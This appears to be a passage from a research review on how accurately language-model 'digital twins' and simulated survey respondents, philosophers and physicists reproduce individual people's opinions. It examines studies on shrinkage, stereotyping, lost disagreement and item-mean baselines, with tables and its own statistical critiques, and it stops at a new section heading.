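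Even a perfect model could not predict individuals' answers well from personal data that is only weakly related to those answers. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured this relation with ordinary regressions on human data. Americans' backgrounds, attitudes and habits accounted for about 72% of the variance in how they voted in the 2012 presidential election. The available personal data accounted for at most about 11% of the variance in judgements such as whether a message is toxic, polite or ironic.

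### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds, which they call insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than the human answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the empty persona's answers than to the people's, with average differences of 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins shrink too far toward the underlying model.

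These two findings support that conclusion less than they seem to. A calibrated predictor with a correlation of 0.2 has only a fifth of the human spread. Its predictions are also much closer to the average than to the people they describe, and they would be closer to the people only if the correlation were above about 0.7.

By this standard, some of the twins' answers varied too much. On the three advertising practices where their ratings varied at all, the ratings had 36% to 57% of the human spread, although their correlations with people's actual ratings were near zero. On government help for the poor, the twins' answers varied more than people's did, with an SD of 1.65 against 1.28. A correlation of 0.62 would have justified an SD of about 0.8.

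A clearer fault is that the twins' answers clustered around the wrong average. On a typical outcome, their average differed from the human average by 0.35 human standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that an estimate with this much error is about as accurate as the average answer of ten people. Shrinking predictions toward the average loses much of its benefit if the model's average is wrong.

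One piece of evidence for stereotyping is that the full twins' answers differed from those of the demographics-only twins by just 0.132, less than from those of either the empty persona or the people. This too could partly be sensible caution, but other results show real exaggeration. In a study of hidden fees, conservative participants supported price regulation less than liberal ones did, and the twins widened the gap by overstating liberals' support.

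The same thing happens in Europe. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 attitude questions. Among the real people, the profile accounted for 19% of the variance in answers, so a calibrated predictor's answers would have 19% of the human variance. The profile-driven part of the synthetic answers had 62% of the human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. The models exaggerated the differences between types of people and largely missed the differences between people of the same type. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for a profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. The typical answer correlated at 0.44 with the actual person's, so reporting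 it would have worked better.

An emulation that treated schools of thought the same way would make a researcher's views more typical of their school than they really are. This error would differ from reverting to the consensus of the whole field, and it could make the emulation look pleasingly distinctive.

The twins showed representation bias, in that they tended to be more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Shrinkage helps explain the result for moderates, but it does not obviously explain the effect of education and income. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data represent some groups better than others. For a researcher with heterodox views, education would make the twin more accurate, but the views would probably make it less so.

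The twins' ideological biases did not follow a simple left–right pattern. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay higher taxes for everyone's health care, and more relaxed about companies using algorithms to hire staff. A twin could also have information about which party its person favoured and still not reproduce the partisanship that usually goes with it. In one study, participants judged imaginary acquaintances with different histories of political donations. The human participants preferred someone who gave to their own party over someone who gave to neither, whereas the twins preferred the non-donor. The twins also gave extra credit to someone who donated to both parties to find common ground, and the human participants did not.

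Hyper-rationality means that twins show more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they emulate. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge. They also failed to reproduce some common irrationalities, except famous ones. People often stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, and a well-known 2003 paper demonstrated this default effect with organ donation. In the mega-study, the human participants showed no default effect for organ donation but did show one for green electricity, a less familiar set-up. Their twins showed the effect for organ donation but not for green electricity. Earlier research had also found that reminding people about accuracy makes them less inclined to share false news. The reminder had no such effect on the participants, who were looking at entertaining headlines, but it worked on their twins. In both studies, the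 twins' behavior matched the published findings rather than the behavior of the participants.

Most of these distortions shrink but do not disappear when simulations draw on fuller self-reports, including interviews, according to *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024).

### What the personal data do add

The twins' correlation with their human counterparts was positive in 157 of the 164 outcomes, and statistically significant in 97. It rose with each addition of personal information, from 0.080 to 0.145 to 0.197, so the model did extract something from the earlier answers beyond demographics. Correlations tended to be higher on questions about cognition, personality, conflict and people's dealings with technology. They tended to be lower on questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others, and on politics, despite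 the good result on helping the poor. When the twins rated the creativity of other people's ideas for apps, their ratings had no significant correlation with those of their human counterparts, which is discouraging for attempts to copy a researcher's taste.

Changing the set-up made little difference. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so it gave its most likely answer instead of a random draw, raised the average correlation to 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1, two versions of Gemini and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's answers did not significantly improve on the original. These models are all at least a year old, so newer ones may do better. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that newer models and richer information helped on some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people a study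 would need to question.

To judge whether the model or the data was at fault, Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost can't predict answers to a question until it has seen some real ones, so for each outcome they trained it on some participants' earlier answers and their real answers to the new question, then had it predict the answers of the rest of the panel. Even after training on 650 participants, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the 500 questions contain only modest information about the new outcomes, although a better method or a larger sample might exceed 0.29 by finding patterns that XGBoost missed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) similarly treats every digital twin as a lossy copy, because no set of inputs fully captures a person.

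The same comparison provides the strongest argument for the twins. XGBoost needed about 180 participants' answers to the new question to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy, whereas the twins had seen none. Few research fields could persuade 180 members to answer every new question, and when a question has only just arisen, there are no answers to train on. In that case, a language model may offer the only systematic prediction available.

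Such a prediction is more useful for comparing people than for stating what any one of them thinks. It might help someone guess which of two researchers would be more sceptical of a proposal, but the typical twin is weak even at this. If answers are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.197 means that twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At the 0.555 reached on the question about lack of control, the figure would be about 69%.

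## How much of a person's distinctive opinion a model recovers

A correlation of about 0.2 between twins and people could arise because the twins miss opinions that people really hold, or because people answer too inconsistently for anyone to predict them much better. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguish these explanations using people who answered the same questions twice. Those people were fairly consistent, and the twins missed most of what was consistent in their answers.

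### The parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and treat it as a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question, and the other three terms make up the person's deviation from it. The person signal is a stable tendency to answer higher or lower than other people, averaged over all the questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of the deviation specific to one question. Noise is the part that changes when the person answers again.

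In this invented example, a woman named Ruth rates her support for three policies on two occasions.

| Policy | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise, first time | First answer | Noise, second time | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing AI developers | 50 | +5 | +20 | +5 | 80 | −5 | 70 |
| Higher fuel tax | 30 | +5 | −15 | −5 | 15 | +5 | 25 |
| Free public transport | 60 | +5 | −5 | +10 | 70 | 0 | 60 |

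Ruth supports policies slightly more than other people do, but we learn little about her from that. Her unusual enthusiasm for licensing and her dislike of fuel tax are much more distinctive. Both are part of the person-by-item signal, as is a researcher's unorthodox view on a single topic.

Nobody can observe these parts directly. A single answer of 80 might reflect firm support or a careless click. Two answers from each of many people make it possible to estimate how large the parts are. Let *s* be the stable part of a deviation, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the noise on the two occasions. The two deviations are then *d*₁ = *s* + *e*₁ and *d*₂ = *s* + *e*₂. If the noise is unrelated to *s* and to the noise on the other occasion, the two deviations have only *s* in common, so

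corr(*d*₁, *d*₂) = Var(*s*) / (Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)).

The correlation, without being squared, is therefore the stable share of the variance. Averaging each person's stable deviations over many questions separates the person signal from the person-by-item signal. In practice, Ahn and colleagues estimate all the parts together with a statistical model.

### Most of the distinctive part is question-specific

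They applied this method to 49 of the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, the panel behind the digital twins of the previous section. Each participant's two answers to a question were typically about four weeks apart. Toubia and colleagues had given each participant the same experimental version of a question both times, so changes in wording cannot explain changes in the answers.

The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. Of the stable part, 54.8 percentage points were specific to the question and only 6.4 came from people's general tendencies. Some of this stability may come from participants remembering their first answer or misreading a question the same way twice. Even so, a good predictor could still account for a lot of the variance.

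The twins, which used GPT-4.1 mini and had no access to either answer, found little of it.

| Source of the prediction | Share of person signal recovered | Share of person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 32% | 10% |
| The person's own earlier answer | 88% | 58% |

Even a person's earlier answer to the same question recovers well short of 100%, because that answer is noisy too. The question-specific variance in a single answer is 54.8 points of signal and 37.5 points of noise, so an earlier answer should recover about 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, of the signal, which is close to the measured figure. An earlier answer recovered almost six times as much of a person's question-specific opinion as a twin given the rest of their record.

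### Twins against the item mean

Ahn and colleagues also compared twins with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of other participants' answers to the same question. They used Twin-2K-500, the mega-study and two further datasets, the American National Election Studies (ANES) and SocSci210. ANES is a long-running political survey for which earlier researchers had generated answers with GPT-3. SocSci210 gathers 210 social science experiments, and its developers fine-tuned a model on 170 of them and kept 40 for testing.

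| Dataset | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of item mean | De-meaned R-squared of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.28% |
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.44% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210, held-out studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.83% |

The datasets define accuracy differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The item mean beat the model in every row, but it has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the question, which the model doesn't have. When a question is new to a research field, there may be no item mean to use. The models also do worse partly because their average answers differ from people's. In the mega-study, the twins' item means followed the human ones fairly well (a correlation of 0.77) but missed them by 8.6 points on average.

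De-meaned R-squared gives a model no credit for predicting the average. It subtracts the mean human answer to each question from every answer and prediction, then squares the correlation between the resulting deviations across all person-question pairs. A model that predicts the mean for everyone has no deviations to correlate, so it scores zero. The upper limit in Twin-2K-500 is the stable share, 61.2%, and the twins reach 5.28%, about a twelfth of that. ANES has the highest figure, mainly because of two of its four questions, on party and ideology. On patriotism, the model explained only 0.05% of the variance.

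These measures explain how two studies of the same twins reached opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues compared the twins' accuracy with how well participants reproduced their own answers on a retest. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins reached 89.0% of the retest figure, but predicting the average answer to each question reached 92.6%. Peng and colleagues instead correlated the twins' answers with people's answers separately for each question, and making the same prediction for everyone cannot raise that correlation. The twins predicted typical answers well but were poor at predicting how an individual would differ from them.

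Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same combination when they reran the Twin-2K-500 tasks with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions *within* a person were much higher, but these also need to be compared with a baseline. In the mega-study, a person's answers across questions had an average correlation of 0.350 with their twin's answers and 0.415 with other people's average answers.

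Researchers have rarely made this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used models in place of people and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six, which include the study of agents built from two-hour interviews, reported an item-mean baseline.

### More information and other models

In the mega-study, richer personal information did improve the twins. These results are for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero:

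| Information about the person | De-meaned R-squared | Points of person-by-item signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.21 |
| Demographics | 2.19% | 3.11 |
| Summary of psychological traits | 2.50% | 2.46 |
| Full record | 4.44% | 4.31 |

The last column is in percentage points of the variance in deviations. Ahn and colleagues estimate that about 48 points could have been recovered, assuming that answers in the mega-study were as stable as in Twin-2K-500. Fourteen demographic answers supplied nearly three quarters of the question-specific signal that the twins recovered from the full record. Hundreds more answers about personality, ability and economic preferences added little more than one point.

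Switching to other models from 2025 changed the score less than changing the information the model received. With the full record, GPT-4.1 scored 3.05% at its default temperature, DeepSeek 3.44%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.81% and GPT-5 2.19%. In Twin-2K-500, scores stayed between 3.87% and 6.21% across variations in prompt, format and model. Fine-tuning on participants' answers lowered the recovery of question-specific opinion in both datasets.

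### Topics the record bears on and topics it does not

The average over all 49 questions combines topics on which the twins did quite well with topics on which they recovered almost nothing. Ten questions asked participants how strongly they supported various policies, such as increasing deportations. Ten more asked them to estimate the percentage of the public that supported each policy. The other 29 came from experiments on judgement, in which participants rated, for example, a doctor's decision to operate.

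All of these were silent topics in the report's terms, because the twins' prompts contained none of the 49 answers. The topics differed in how closely the rest of the record related to them. The table gives percentage points of the variance in deviations within each set of questions.

| Questions | Stable person-by-item signal | Recovered by twin | Recovered by earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies (10) | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
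| Estimated public support (10) | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Remaining questions (29) | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

On questions about people's own support for policies, their twins recovered roughly a quarter of the stable question-specific signal. On the other 29 questions, the twins recovered less than 1% of it. Noise cannot explain the difference, because people's answers to those 29 questions contained almost as much of this signal, and their own earlier answers predicted it far better than the twins did.

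The contents of the record plausibly explain this. The record included each person's party, political ideology and religion, and their answers to a scale of environmental values, all of which are relevant to support for policies. It is less clear what in the record would reveal someone's opinion of a doctor's decision. In that experiment, people judged the decision more kindly when the operation succeeded than when it failed, while the twins all called it correct or clearly correct in both cases.

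The questions about public support suggest that a political subject is not enough for a model to recover a person's distinctive opinion. Party and ideology are good clues to whether Ruth wants a higher fuel tax, but weaker clues to how popular she thinks it is. However, other differences between the two kinds of question could also explain the contrast. Participants rated their own support on a five-point scale and estimated public support on a slider from 0 to 100, and their estimates were less stable than their ratings.

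The survey results suggest that an emulation could recover a useful part of a researcher's views on licensing if the researcher has written at length about regulation, and almost none if the researcher specializes in the mathematics of neural networks. The results cannot give the actual percentages for researchers, because the participants were members of the public answering multiple-choice questions.

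### Missing information or unused information

A low recovery rate could mean that the personal data lacked the necessary information or that the model failed to use it. Knowing that an opinion is stable is not enough to distinguish the two, because people can hold firm opinions unrelated to anything else they have said.

To test how well the records could predict answers, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they fitted the model to some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers from their records. Its de-meaned R-squared was 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28% for the twins, and 9.00% in the mega-study, compared with 4.44% for the twins.

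The records therefore contained at least two to three times as much usable information as the twins extracted. But 15.35% is only a quarter of the 61.2% that was stable. Most of the remaining signal was absent from the records or too complex for a linear model to capture.

Like XGBoost in the mega-study, however, the regression learned from other people's answers to the question it was predicting, so "unused" is too harsh a description of the gap. The regression could learn, say, that anxious people rate a certain gamble as less attractive, while a twin had to infer whether anxiety mattered and in which direction. Some of the information in the record was perhaps impossible to interpret without other people's answers. An emulation of a researcher would face this difficulty on any question that colleagues had not yet answered. Ahn and colleagues give the regression's score for all 49 questions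 together, so the score also does not explain why recovery was so low on the 29 judgement questions.

A more direct test is to vary how much of a person's data a model gets. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, used two surveys of about 20 questions each, one on automated cars and one on light electric vehicles. They gave three models a random 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and asked for the rest. All three models predicted people's answers better when given half of them than when given a fifth. The researchers also tested a simple program that picks whichever answer is closest in wording to one the person has already given. In the electric-vehicle survey, the language models did no better than this program when they had only about four answers per person.

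Their measure of agreement gives some credit for predicting typical answers. But the models and surveys were the same, so the improvement from 20% to 50% must come from the extra answers, and missing information was at least part of the problem. The models did better on automated cars, especially when given little information about the person. The researchers suggest that training data may have helped, since the automated-car survey is public and its topic is widely studied, while the electric-vehicle data are not public.

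Wang and colleagues argue that missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In their 12 reconstructed experiments, the median correlation between twins and people in the same experimental condition was only 0.028. They also examined a study in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each simulated person's party was in the prompt and clearly relevant, yet the best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of only 0.222. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correlation compares people within the same party, so a model could make perfect use of party membership without raising it.

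The relevance of personal data seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire, giving them only the items most closely related to the traits worked nearly as well as giving them the full record, and sometimes better. Demographics alone worked much worse.

### More variety than the evidence supports

If twins returned the average whenever the record gave no guidance, their fallback would be ordinary shrinkage. Under the calibration rule, the spread of their answers, as a fraction of the human spread, would then equal their correlation with the human answers. In the mega-study, a de-meaned R-squared of 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, so the twins' answers should have had about 21% of the human spread, but on the median question they had 63%.

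The correlation in this comparison pools all the questions, while the 63% is a median across separate questions. Errors in the twins' averages also lower the pooled correlation slightly, and removing them raises it to 0.24. For the same twins, Peng and colleagues averaged the correlations for separate questions and got 0.232. None of these correlations is nearly high enough to justify the 63%, though individual questions may still be well calibrated. The gap is similar in Twin-2K-500 (0.23 and 58%) and SocSci210 (0.14 and 49%).

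Random sampling probably explains little of the extra variety, because the models in all three datasets ran at temperature zero, which largely removes randomness. Some of the variety may come from the answer format. A model that must choose a whole number from 1 to 5 cannot answer 3.2, so a slight leaning may become a definite answer. Stereotypes are another likely source, since models exaggerate the differences between types of people.

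Twins therefore vary less than people do, but more than the information they have captured justifies. Peng and colleagues inferred the opposite, that the shrinkage was excessive.

This excess has a cost. Let *r* be the correlation between predicted and actual deviations, and *k* the spread of the predictions as a fraction of the human spread. If the averages are right, the expected squared error, as a fraction of the human variance, is

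1 − 2*rk* + *k*².

Predicting the item mean for everyone makes *k* zero and the error 1. Individual predictions improve on that only if *k* is less than 2*r*. With *r* at 0.24 and *k* at 0.63, the error is about 1.09, so the differences the twins predict between people would make their predictions about 9% worse than the item mean. A calibrated predictor with the same correlation would be about 6% better than the item mean. This helps explain how the twins could contain real information about individuals and still predict less accurately than a baseline that has none.

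*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared real people with people simulated from demographics alone. It treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. Under the main settings, all six models covered the real population less well than a procedure that drew each answer separately, using the frequencies of real people's answers. Llama 3.3 70B produced combinations of answers that were too close to typical ones. In the political survey, Qwen3.5-9B left many real people without a close match and also produced combinations unusually far from those of any real respondent.

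If an emulated researcher disagrees with the field consensus on a topic that the real researcher's corpus does not address, that is weak evidence that the real researcher disagrees too. The model may have inferred the view from the rest of the corpus, or it may have produced a disagreement that the corpus does not support.

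## Simulated philosophers and artificial agreement among experts

Unlike most survey respondents, researchers often have a worked-out theory behind their answers, and they disagree with colleagues who have read the same arguments. Philosophy is a good field for testing whether emulations preserve this disagreement, because philosophers have recorded their positions in unusual detail.

In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 completed it. Everyone received at least 50 questions and could go on to answer 100. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 52% accepted or leaned toward the view that the mind is physical, while 32% took the opposite side. Respondents split almost evenly on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, with 38% for and 42% against. Atheists outnumbered theists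 67% to 19%.

Some of these views are correlated, such as theism and physicalism about the mind (−0.52). But when Bourget and Chalmers searched for the ten answers that best predicted the others, those ten explained only 11.9% of the variance in the rest. Even a complete list of a philosopher's main commitments would therefore not be enough to predict most of their other opinions, at least with a method that only adds up correlations.

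### A professional profile and a hundred questions

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether language models could reproduce the disagreement among philosophers. They collected profiles and survey answers for 277 philosophers from PhilPeople, an online directory of the profession. They gave each profile to seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and a second copy of Llama that they had tuned on older survey answers.

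The prompt listed where the philosopher worked, where and when they got their PhD, and their areas of specialisation and interest. It included nothing the philosopher had written, so every question was a silent topic. This is harder than emulating someone from their books, as other researchers have done with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so poor results here don't show that emulation from a corpus would also fail. The prompt was also flawed because its sample answers all endorsed physicalism, which could have made the simulated philosophers more alike on that question.

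Shi and Haupt scored each answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured the variance within each question. The variance averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers, 0.043 for Claude and 0.026 for GPT-5.1, with the other models in between. Claude gave all its simulated philosophers the same answer on ten questions, and Llama did so on seven. One of Llama's seven was whether a statue and the lump of clay it consists of are one thing or two. In the full survey, 30% of philosophers said one and 42% said two.

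The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rule. On the project's website, Shi and Haupt use a different rule for questions with several options, which gives a variance of 0.071 for people and 0.020 to 0.040 for models. The variance is higher for people under both rules.

Simulations of the general public can lose far more variety than simulations of philosophers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and found that the simulations kept about 24% of the human standard deviation. The variances of 0.026 and 0.043 imply that the simulated philosophers kept roughly 65% to 83%.

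Those percentages are high for predictions made from a professional profile. To be calibrated, the predictions would need a correlation of at least 0.65 with the real answers. In the full survey, very few correlations between a philosopher's specialism and a position reach even 0.3. Several facts about a person can together predict better than any one of them, but the simulated philosophers, like the digital twins, probably still vary more than their profiles justify.

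Shi and Haupt also ran the models at temperature zero, which would reduce variety in the answers even with a perfect model of the field. If the profiles contain no clue about the statue and the clay, for example, the best single guess is "two" for all 277 philosophers. Sampling from the model's range of possible answers might restore some disagreement, but Shi and Haupt leave that test to future work.

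### When the specialism decides the answer

The remaining variety often followed the philosophers' specialisms much too closely. Shi and Haupt computed about 9,000 correlations per model between profile items and survey positions. They report that the strongest correlation was 0.29 in the full PhilPapers Survey and 0.57 among their 277 philosophers, compared with 0.93 in GPT-5.1.

The figure for the full survey is too low. Bourget and Chalmers's tables include a correlation of 0.48 between specialising in the philosophy of religion and believing that a designer explains why the universe's physical constants permit life. The strongest correlation in GPT-5.1 is therefore about twice the strongest human one, rather than the three times that Shi and Haupt calculate.

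The figure of 0.57 isn't a reliable benchmark either. The philosophers answered only 19 questions each on average, which left 81% of the human data blank and about 53 people per question. With so few people and 9,000 correlations, chance alone would make the strongest correlation about 0.5. Noise also explains why the average correlation was slightly stronger among the real philosophers (0.099) than in any model (0.077 to 0.091). Chance can't explain a correlation of 0.93, though, because the models answered many more of the questions.

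The full survey gives a better idea of which links are real.

| Specialism | Position | Correlation in full survey | Correlation in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion | God exists | 0.40 | 0.88 (GPT-5.1) |
| Philosophy of religion | A designer explains fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.81 (Claude) |
| Philosophy of biology | Biological view of personal identity | Not among the strongest links | 0.93 (GPT-5.1) |
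| Logic | Logicism about mathematics | Not among the strongest links | 0.89 (GPT-5.1) |

In the first two rows, the models exaggerated a real tendency. Among philosophers who took a side on God's existence, 78% of specialists in religion were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. A model that always gives its best guess will make every philosopher of religion a theist and everyone else an atheist. Each guess is reasonable, but together they produce a correlation of 1 between specializing in religion and being a theist.

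The last two rows are harder to defend. On the biological view, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. Philosophers of biology study evolution, genes and species, and nothing in the survey suggests that they are especially drawn to this view. Logicism holds that mathematics is ultimately part of logic. Only 12% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward it, and specialists in the philosophy of mathematics were less sympathetic than others, yet GPT-5.1 tied it closely to logicians. In both cases, the specialism and the position have similar names, which fits Shi and Haupt's suspicion that the models rely on associations between words.

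Ancient philosophy is a less clear-cut example. In all seven models, simulated specialists in the field were more likely than other philosophers to accept an Aristotelian account of practical reason (reasoning about what to do). The gap averaged 69 percentage points in the models, compared with 2 in the human sample. But the sample included fewer than five such specialists, so the human figure is unreliable. Shi and Haupt also cite a gap of 26 points from the full survey, apparently because they misread a correlation of 0.26 as a percentage. Since ancient philosophers make up only about 6% of respondents, that correlation corresponds to a gap of roughly 50 points. The models probably overstated a real difference, but by much less than the comparison with the sample suggests.

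### The profession's view and the subfield's view

An emulation can therefore replace an expert's actual opinion with either the common view of the profession or the stereotype of a subfield. Suppose GPT-5.1 receives the profiles of a theist who works on the theory of knowledge and an atheist who works on the philosophy of religion. Given the correlation of 0.88, it will probably predict that the first is an atheist, because most philosophers are, and that the second is a theist, because most philosophers of religion are.

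Neither mistake is rare, since more than half of the theists in the full survey worked outside the philosophy of religion, and about a fifth of the philosophers of religion who took a side were atheists.

The difference matters when checking an emulation for reversion to consensus. Comparing its answers with the average of the whole field would expose the mistake about the theist but not the one about the atheist, because the atheist's simulated opinion is unusual among philosophers. An emulation of a specialist in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might similarly overstate the real researcher's confidence in interpretability.

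A model may also be wrong about what the common view is. When Bourget and Chalmers ran an earlier version of the survey in 2009, they asked philosophers to estimate how their colleagues would answer, and found the estimates quite inaccurate (*What do philosophers believe?*, 2014). If philosophers misjudge their own profession, a model that learned about it from their writing could easily make the same mistake.

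### Which questions the models predicted well

Shi and Haupt measured the models' typical error (root mean squared error) on each question, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The error was smallest (0.114) on which beings have minds, a topic where nearly all philosophers agree that other adult humans are conscious. It was largest on whether the philosophers would choose immortality (0.485), followed by arguments for God's existence (0.452) and the choice between capitalism and socialism (0.444). Shi and Haupt conclude that models do well where the profession has reached a consensus and badly where answers depend on personal conviction.

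That is roughly right about the size of the errors, but it doesn't show where the models best capture individual views. Always predicting the average human answer would give an error equal to the standard deviation of the answers, which is about 0.41 for arguments for God's existence and about 0.045 for other minds. The models did only slightly worse than this baseline on arguments for God's existence, but their error was more than twice the baseline on other minds, the question they appeared to predict best.

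Two of the questions with the largest errors have clear majority answers. About 75% of philosophers consider capital punishment impermissible (error 0.402), and 71% think true contradictions are impossible (error 0.427). A model that confidently gave everyone the majority answer would make errors of about this size, because squaring heavily penalizes confident mistakes about dissenters. Large errors on a fairly settled question may mean that a model had learned the consensus and predicted it even for people who reject it. The averages also hide big differences between models. In the philosophy of religion, Claude's error was 0.19 and the untuned Llama's was 0.69, which is worse than answering "agnostic" for everyone.

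### Tuning on philosophers' answers

Shi and Haupt tried to improve Llama with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They used 3,434 answers from 226 philosophers in the 2009 survey, training the model to prefer each philosopher's actual answer to its opposite, such as "accept" over "reject".

Tuning reduced the model's error in some areas, from 0.69 to 0.32 in the philosophy of religion and from 0.54 to 0.25 in applied ethics. The general pattern of correlations between questions also became more human, and a measure of the mismatch between the model's range of correlations and the human range fell by 60%.

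But the answers became less varied overall. Average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and the number of questions on which every simulated philosopher gave the same answer rose from 7 to 15. One of those questions was whether conscious states are identical to brain states. Answers to a few questions became more varied, and much more so on whether consciousness consists in the functions a mental state performs.

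Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have had too few examples or learned a single "correct" answer to each question. This outcome is unsurprising because the 2009 answers used for training came without explicit demographic information. Llama could learn from them which positions were popular and which went together, but very little about which kinds of philosopher held them. At temperature zero, a model that has learned only which position is more popular will give that answer for everyone.

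The 60% reduction also makes the improvement in correlations sound larger than it is. After tuning, Llama's correlations for particular pairs of questions matched the human ones only slightly better (0.083, up from 0.064, where 1 is a perfect match). But the human correlations are themselves very noisy. With 81% of answers missing, only about ten philosophers would have answered both questions in a typical pair if the gaps were random.

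Missing data also complicate the study's comparison of how models and humans disagree. Shi and Haupt looked for a few underlying dimensions that could summarise all the disagreements. The six most important accounted for 28% to 34% of the variance in the models' answers but only 22% in the human answers, which they took as evidence that models oversimplify philosophical disagreement. In the full survey, six dimensions accounted for about 36%, but Bourget and Chalmers had filled in the missing answers statistically, which can make views look more orderly than they are. Neither human figure is therefore enough to establish whether models oversimplify.

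### Do models reproduce experts' opinions after all?

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can Machines Philosophize?*. They used an existing survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about scientific realism from 0 to 100, including "Electrons exist" and "General relativity is a true theory." Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is.

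Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5 answer as each of the 535 people. Each physicist's prompt gave their field, their years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. Each philosopher's prompt gave their declared position in the debate, such as structural realism, the view that a theory's mathematical structure deserves more trust than the objects it describes. The philosophers' prompts therefore included information directly relevant to the questions, which Shi and Haupt had withheld.

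The simulated and human averages differed by 8.4 points per statement for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the simulated and real populations held very similar views on average. The gap varied a good deal between statements. Among physicists, it was 0.3 points on the existence of electrons but 24.6 points on whether general relativity is merely a tool for making predictions. Newer models came no closer to the physicists' answers, with gaps of 8.6 points for GPT-4 and 8.5 for GPT-5-nano.

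Although the average answers were similar, the simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the real ones did, much as the simulated philosophers had. The standard deviation of the human answers was larger than the model's by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The model's answers clustered around a central value, whereas people's answers were spread almost evenly across the scale or piled up near one end. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge these differences and that the match between individual people and their simulated counterparts can be limited.

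The two studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera emphasise that a model can estimate the average opinion of a group of experts fairly well, while Shi and Haupt emphasise that it loses the disagreement within the group. GPT-3.5's results show both.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the simulated experts were more consistent than the real ones, being less likely to endorse both a realist statement and one that opposes realism. They suggest, provocatively, that machines may be better philosophers if coherence is the standard. The consistency may partly result from the procedure, since the model answered all 30 statements in a single reply. In an emulation, extra consistency is an error, because real researchers hold combinations of views that aren't fully consistent, and some heterodox positions begin as such combinations.

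The one real difference between the results is that GPT-3.5 shrank a gap between two groups of experts, while Shi and Haupt's models often exaggerated such gaps. GPT-3.5 made physicists more realist than philosophers, as they are in reality, but by only 2.3 points instead of 4.3. The answer format could be responsible, since a scale from 0 to 100 can record slight tendencies that a choice between "accept" and "reject" may exaggerate. But the studies also used different models and questions, so only an experiment that varied the format alone could confirm this.

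## Which default the model falls back on

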